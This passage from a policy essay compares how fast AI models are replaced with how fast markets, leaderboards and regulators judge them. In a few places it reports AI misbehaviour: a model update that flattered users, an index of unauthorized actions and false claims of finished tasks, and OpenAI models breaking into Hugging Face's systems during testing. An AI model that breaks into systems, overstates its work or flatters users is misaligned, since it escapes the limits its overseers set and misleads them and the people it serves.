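| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 40% of the May 2025 cohort was active at month 5, well above later cohorts |
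| GPT-4o mini | The July 2024 launch cohort stayed, and later ones left quickly |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | No cohort stayed |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | Some users left and came back |

Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect. When a new model is the first that can do a task people need done, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. People who arrive later tend to have tasks that several models can handle, so they keep trying others. This explanation is plausible, but the records can't confirm it because they don't include the tasks. The earliest users of a model may simply be more committed customers. Later users also had less time with the model before they could switch to a successor.

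Even in the most loyal cohorts, about 60% of users were inactive by month 5. If a model were replaced as often as Claude Opus, two or three successors would appear in that time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at about 15 cents per million tokens, was among the most used models on the platform, yet no cohort of its users lasted. Across all models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, so price alone explains little about use.

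The study covers one platform and leaves out most corporate use and any model that people run on their own computers. The platform's customers are disproportionately software developers, and one developer's choice can determine which model thousands of app users get. The lead author and one other work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the other three work for OpenRouter. The paper recommends that investors treat early cohorts as a sign of lasting success, which is a reason to want independent data before relying on it.

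By late January 2026, the vast majority of ChatGPT usage had moved to GPT-5.2, a model from the previous month, according to OpenAI. Most people go along with a company's change to the default model in an app, whereas developers usually name a model in their software's code, and it stays there until somebody edits the line. This helps explain why, as Tunguz found, most of the text on OpenRouter goes to models below the state of the art. Organizations that use ChatGPT get some extra time to switch. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes automatic moves to the newest models, with some older ones available for a limited transition period.

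### Picking the best of 27 scores

Users also select models by voting. On Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena in 2023, a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses a statistical model to convert the wins and losses into scores. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two. The results come quickly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on a coding leaderboard one day after its launch and on the main text leaderboard two days later.

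*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March.

Every score depends partly on luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation due to chance is 10 points. The best of 27 such scores will on average be two standard deviations too high. The table assumes a developer's variants have an average true score of 1,200.

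| 27 private variants | Published score of the best | Its true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical, 1,200 votes each | 1,220 | 1,200 |
| True scores vary by 10 points, 1,200 votes each | 1,228 | 1,214 |
| True scores vary by 10 points, 4,800 votes each | 1,222 | 1,218 |

"Vary by 10 points" means a standard deviation of 10. In the top row, the developer has gained 20 points by luck. A rival that entered only one model, with a true score of 1,210, would rank lower about four times in five, despite having the better model. In the middle row, half of the gain is luck and half is real, because the developer has also found a better variant. Collecting more votes reduces the gain that comes from luck.

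Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the Arena leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap can be expected by chance. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter multiple variants. It estimated the advantage from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it would fade as new votes came in. The arithmetic behind the table gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is reasonable. Singh and colleagues' simulated gains look too large, at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Ten identical variants would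 produce a 100-point gain only if their scores were as noisy as scores based on about 30 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that finding the best variant is the purpose of a benchmark.

I think Arena is right about how much luck contributes. But fresh votes can't correct the other problem, which is that the winning variant is the one best at winning votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version, Llama 4 Maverick, which is one of the two models that kept no lasting cohort on OpenRouter. The two results don't contradict each other, because voters and developers used different models, but anyone who chose Llama 4 by its early rank was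 misled.

Training on Arena's data may have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge.

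### What Arena changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. Developers may still test several variants. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena now publishes the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, which makes a four-place difference between identical copies less misleading.

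Arena has also started to measure more than preference. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents that tracks whether users download the files a model makes or ask it to try again, among other behavior. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorized actions and false claims of having finished a task. Some of these measures had to be fixed within months. One score rewarded models for fixing mistakes after a user pointed them out, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

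Charm gives a model less of an advantage on the new measures, but they are still taken during the session, so code that becomes difficult to maintain six months later would pass all of them.

### Does fast switching solve the problem?

Users can leave a bad model within minutes, so one could argue that none of this matters much. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update five days after the rollout began, while a medical trial of it would have taken a year or more. On OpenRouter, good new models often reached heavy use within weeks. A developer that expects to lose customers that quickly has a strong reason to fix faults before release. Frequent switching also limits harm that builds up slowly, because users spend less time with any one model.

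This is convincing for faults that people can see. Users are probably better than any formal test at noticing when a model has become slower, ruder or worse at their particular job. But the April episode supports the argument less than it seems to. Users in the trial liked the update, and the public got rid of it only because OpenAI noticed the problem, agreed that it was one and still had the old version to restore. A milder form of flattery might have pleased people in the trial just as much without causing alarm over the weekend, and OpenAI would have had no reason to remove it.

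Switching also makes slow harm harder to trace. If a problem takes 12 weeks to appear and a person changes models every four weeks, three models could be responsible. None would get a bad rating for it, and the person might not suspect any of them.

A developer could keep a randomly chosen group of willing users on an older version for several months and compare how they fare with people who have moved to the new one. The company would have to pay to keep running the old model. Volunteers would have been easy to find for GPT-4o, since some users campaigned to keep it. Comparing those campaigners with everyone else would be a poor test, because whatever drew them to the model might also affect how they fared, but a company could randomly assign some of them to stay and others to switch.

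## Lawmakers and regulators: rules written for earlier models

Only governments can make everyone stop using a model, and they can also require developers to test models before selling them. But most of their rules take years to write, and then apply to models that didn't exist when drafting began. In 2026 the European Union postponed rules it had first proposed five years earlier, while the US government forced a new model off the market three days after its launch.

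### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written about the pacing problem since at least 2011. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he describes it as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. In earlier work, he attributed the problem to many laws being written as if the technology they cover will not change, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower at changing those laws. As an example of how long the problem can last, he says people told him around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and 15 years later the US still had no law specific to it.

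Marchant recommends "soft law," meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts can't directly enforce. Organizations can write these quickly and drop the ones that fail. But about two-thirds of the 634 AI soft law programs that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. The programs that worked better often had an indirect penalty. For example, leading scientific journals won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed the agreed standards.

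The British technology scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty, which scholars now call Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on the technology that "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming."

Rapid replacement affects both sides of Collingridge's dilemma. A developer that releases a new model every two months can change course often, so no single model has to become permanent. But by the time people understand a model, they have moved on from it. People can also come to depend on a model quickly, as the protests over GPT-4o showed only 15 months after its release. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find early and correct easily. In April 2025, OpenAI could correct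 a mistake because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o to restore.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to application

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious law on AI so far. The table shows when its provisions apply, along with earlier steps in the legislation and some leading models of the time. The dates of application come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

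| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Leading models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 | GPT-3 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts a version with rules for general models | 26 | GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final law | 39 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 45 | OpenAI o1, DeepSeek R1 |
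| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 | OpenAI o3, Claude Opus 4 |
| May 2026 | The EU adopts postponements | 61 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | 63 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 79 | |
| August 2028 | Rules for AI inside regulated products apply | 87 | |

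The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, with strict rules for a program that ranks job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, has no single purpose, and the proposal did not define general-purpose AI. Tekla Emborg writes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that this gap caused problems in the final weeks of negotiation, when the treatment of the most advanced models was hotly contested.

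Lawmakers added the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models late, but its duties applied before the rules for high-risk uses, which were in the original proposal. The chapter's duties applied 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, while the high-risk rules will apply 79 months after they were proposed. The Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and the 2024 text gave models already on sale in August 2025 two more years to comply. OpenAI removed one of those models, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT about 18 months before that deadline.

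Most of the remaining delay comes from missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. By then, the Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed companies to a code of practice. Organizations spent much of the time waiting for one another, as they did with the outdated breakpoints in hospital laboratories.

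The EU responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and the EU adopted it 191 days later, on May 29, 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic released four Opus models, the last one the day before adoption. The EU can evidently legislate in about six months when a deadline is close, although here it did so mainly to postpone rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding, calls most of the changes cosmetic, and argues that the EU has only gained time.

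A law that takes effect late can still fit the models in use by then. The rules for hiring software will apply to any program that ranks job applicants, whichever model it runs on, so they should fit the models of December 2027 about as well as those of 2021. The delay harms applicants because they go without the protection for 16 more months. The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and none of the bans depends on a model's size or name. The ninth ban, which the Omnibus added, covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and applies from December 2026.

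### Training operations as an early measure of risk

Rules that apply only to the most powerful models can go out of date faster, because somebody has to define "most powerful." Lawmakers have mostly used the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

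The number of operations used to train a model is about the earliest measure a regulator could have. Developers must reserve chips beforehand, so they know the approximate total before the model exists. Nobody has to interpret the model's behavior, and the rule doesn't affect students and small companies because they can't afford the largest training runs. The count's accuracy as a measure of risk depends on how closely it tracks what a model can do. It tracked this well when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger.

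The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and places the most demanding duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York uses the same threshold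 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

When California chose its threshold, 10^26 was close to the frontier. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, which came out seven months before the governor signed SB 53.

### When better models need less training

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and says that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the 10^26 figure includes the later stages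 of training. A commenter there points out that because the statement covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26.

Four days earlier, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations, saying it would burden smaller developers. He put leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is about ten times Kaplan's upper limit for most Claude models. Both figures could be right, since other companies' models may be larger, but there is no public way to check.

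Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so:

operations needed for the same ability = original operations ÷ 6^years

| Years later | Operations needed | Above California's 10^26 | Above the EU's 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

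A model dangerous enough to regulate in the first row would be just as capable in the last row, but neither law's threshold would cover it. It might be less dangerous by then, because defenders would have had two years to prepare. Software companies, for example, could have fixed the flaws it can find.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them would be ordinary by then, so the law could burden their developers while missing a smaller, more capable model. The paper also considers a moving threshold that would include any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, but regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, and the threshold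 would still miss small models with unusual abilities.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. New models would then arrive no faster than people could judge the earlier ones. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and supports shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and carry out tasks, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

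### Which duties would still apply?

Suppose Anthropic releases a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half of California's threshold.

| Duty | What triggers it | Does it apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: document the model and follow a copyright policy | Any general-purpose model | Yes |
| EU: test for systemic risks and report serious incidents | A model above 10^25 | Yes |
| California: publish a safety framework | A developer with revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, any model above 10^26 | Yes, if Anthropic has another model above the line |
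| California: publish a transparency report at launch | Each new model above 10^26 | No |
| California: report critical safety incidents | An incident involving a model above 10^26 | Generally no |

Kaplan's statement therefore weakens California's law less than it first appears to. A single large training run, even an unfinished one, brings the whole company under the law, and its framework stays public as it releases and retires smaller models. But the duties to inform the public about a particular model don't apply when that model is below the threshold. Anthropic publishes reports on its new models anyway, so the gap would matter more with a company that did only what the law required.

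Successor models complicate the count of training operations. California adds the operations from any later training to those of the original run, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a base model and its developer's further training of it as one model. If a company builds several releases on one base, each small update can push the total closer to the threshold. But the count restarts at zero for a redesigned model trained from scratch, even if it is more capable than the one it replaces.

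Regulators can correct a bad threshold more quickly if they don't need a new statute. The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. Emborg favors this kind of delegation to speed up oversight, although she acknowledges that it gives elected bodies a smaller role. The California Department of Technology has less power. It must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. At the recent pace of Opus releases, about six new models would appear between reviews.

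### Three days to withdraw a model

The US has no general federal law on AI models, but in 2026 its government acted faster than most safety testers. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department went further. It used export controls, which restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which had been out for three days. Anthropic restored both on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the result licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

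In September, six companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. They later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

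The table compares how long each of these measures took with how long legislation took. The last column shows the number of days divided by 60, the average number of days between Opus models.

| Government action | Days | Successors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US: withdrawal of Fable 5, counted from its launch | 3 | 0.05 |
| US: access before release | up to 30 | up to 0.5 |
| US: September accord to deadline for hiring auditors | 93 | 1.6 |
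| US: September accord to minimum standards | 124 | 2.1 |
| EU: proposal to adoption of the Digital Omnibus | 191 | 3.2 |
| California: first frontier AI bill to SB 53 taking effect | 694 | 12 |
| EU: AI Act proposal to rules for high-risk uses | 2,416 | 40 |

The California figure begins with SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The withdrawal shows that a state can respond about as fast as a user when it already has the legal power and the order concerns one company. It also helped that Anthropic runs the models on its own servers, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Passing a law takes much longer because legislators first have to create the power and agree on when officials may use it.

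The speed of the decision doesn't show whether it was right, though. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't judge whether 19 days without the models prevented any harm. The decision was also hard to predict, and a business that had started building on Fable 5 could not have known whether to wait or switch. On the seventh day without the models, Mowshowitz's *AI #173* put the chance of a return by July 1 at a little below even.

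Access for 30 days would be a clear improvement on the two working weeks that METR had with Opus 5.5. It need not delay a launch, because officials can examine the next model while the current one is on sale. But the work accumulates:

models under review at once = length of review ÷ time between releases

Google released four Gemini models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At roughly one model every two weeks, officials who took the full 30 days to review each would always have about two Google models under review. The seven developers in Segreto's data together released a model every eight days, which would put about four under review at once. An agency with enough staff for one thorough review at a time would have to shorten the reviews or skip some models.

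### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators had to deal with frequent software updates before language models became popular. Normally, a company that makes a significant change to a medical device has to submit it to the FDA again. For the most common type of submission, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. A program that changes significantly every 60 days would have a new version before a 90-day review of the previous one ended.

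Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

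For example, a company might sell software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays and plan to retrain it every three months. Its protocol could require every new version to find at least 92% of the cases in a set of 1,000 X-rays that show the condition. The regulator would judge the protocol before the first update, so any later version that passes the test could go to hospitals without waiting for another review.

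However, repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. A version that really finds only 91% of cases would pass this test by chance about one time in seven. If the company tried eight such versions over two years, each on fresh X-rays, the chance of at least one passing would be about 70%. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs a larger test or a stricter passing score than a single approval would. If the company reused the same X-rays instead, it could gradually fit its software to them, much as developers can fit models to a public benchmark.

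These plans would be harder to write for a general model. The FDA requires every planned change to keep the device within its intended use, and a model such as Claude has no single use to specify and test. A medical tool built on Claude does have an intended use, but Anthropic decides when to retrain or withdraw the model, and the toolmaker can't describe in advance a successor that Anthropic hasn't designed yet. The toolmaker's plan could instead require any replacement to pass the same clinical tests. That may work for a narrow task such as summarizing discharge notes. It is less likely to work for open conversations with patients, because the tests would have to anticipate what patients ask and how they phrase it.

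The EU has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes the company specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Neither approach covers new abilities the developer didn't expect, which are among the main things safety testers look for in a new general-purpose model.

### Does law really lag behind technology?

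In *Science at the Bar* (1995), Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, argues that law and technology shape each other, rather than technology advancing by itself and law following. A standard example is the US Supreme Court's 1980 decision that a company could patent a genetically engineered bacterium. The ruling came before the biotechnology industry had much to sell, and it helped persuade investors to fund the industry. AI companies likewise depend on contracts, copyright exceptions and limits on liability. On this view, companies release models at short intervals partly because the law lets them sell a model before anyone outside has finished testing it.

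This is a strong objection to treating the pace of AI as a fact of nature. Emborg makes the related point that governments could answer the pacing problem by slowing development as well as by speeding up oversight, but that AI companies have encouraged the belief that slowing down is impossible. The June withdrawal supports both arguments, since one order stopped the sale of a frontier model. But even if earlier laws helped create the two-month release interval, a new rule that takes two years to pass will still arrive about twelve models later.

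Other critics say that existing law already covers most of the harm. In 2023 the heads of four US agencies declared that AI was not exempt from the laws they enforced against fraud and discrimination. Courts have also applied existing rules to AI systems. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him in February 2024. The tribunal did not need an AI statute, and the airline would have owed the money even if it had replaced the chatbot the next day. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim, brought under a 1976 copyright statute, that it had downloaded pirated books.

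General laws of this kind stay useful as models change because they concern what a company did to someone, whatever technology it used. They work best when a victim can identify the harm and the company responsible, as a traveler who was refused a discount can. Someone who has slowly become dependent on a series of chatbots may not be able to identify either. Compensation also comes too late for the disasters SB 53 addresses, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

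Some people think law should often lag behind technology. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. The history of the AI Act gives this position some support, because the Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models if it had passed quickly in its 2021 form. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the choice of when to legislate an "evidence dilemma." If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

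Waiting helps only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime and the evidence still applies when lawmakers use it. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to collect such evidence, since companies have to disclose how they manage risks and government bodies can check what they say. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic.) *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, also supports starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. People who want to wait and people who want to act now can therefore support the same transparency law.

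### Rules about models and rules about companies

Transparency laws like SB 53 mostly regulate how a company works, so they can outlast any particular model. A requirement that each model pass a named cybersecurity test will lose its value once most models pass, but a company required to explain how it tests for cybersecurity risks must still do so after the test changes. The disadvantage is that the company can choose weak tests. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

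The formula for late test results gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a rule about models starts with an accuracy of 0.8, in the sense that its verdicts correlate 0.8 with real risk, and each new release multiplies that accuracy by 0.9. A vaguer rule about companies starts at 0.5 and loses only 1% per release. The two are equally accurate after about five releases:

0.8 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.5 × 0.99^5 ≈ 0.47

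At one release every two months, this takes ten months. These numbers are invented, but if detailed rules lose accuracy at a similar rate, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law should write it about companies. An agency that can change a rule in a few weeks can make it specific.

California's first year under SB 53 exposed a weakness in rules about companies, too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Legislators had imagined a disaster, but the first incident was a break-in that injured no one. A broader duty to report would have given officials an early warning whatever model was involved. OpenAI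 had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In November, a state report made more sweeping recommendations, which appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. Companies would have to prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

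State-set standards would stop companies from grading themselves by rules they chose. But the standards could go out of date, as the EU's threshold may, unless an agency can revise them without a new law. The shutdown power is less likely to go out of date, because officials would use it in response to what a model was doing at the time. It would also give California something close to the power that the federal government improvised from export controls in June, but openly and with conditions written down beforehand. Testing throughout development would suit embedded evaluators, who already work inside some companies between launches. All of these measures still require legislation, and California's last attempt took almost two years from the first bill to the first legal duty.
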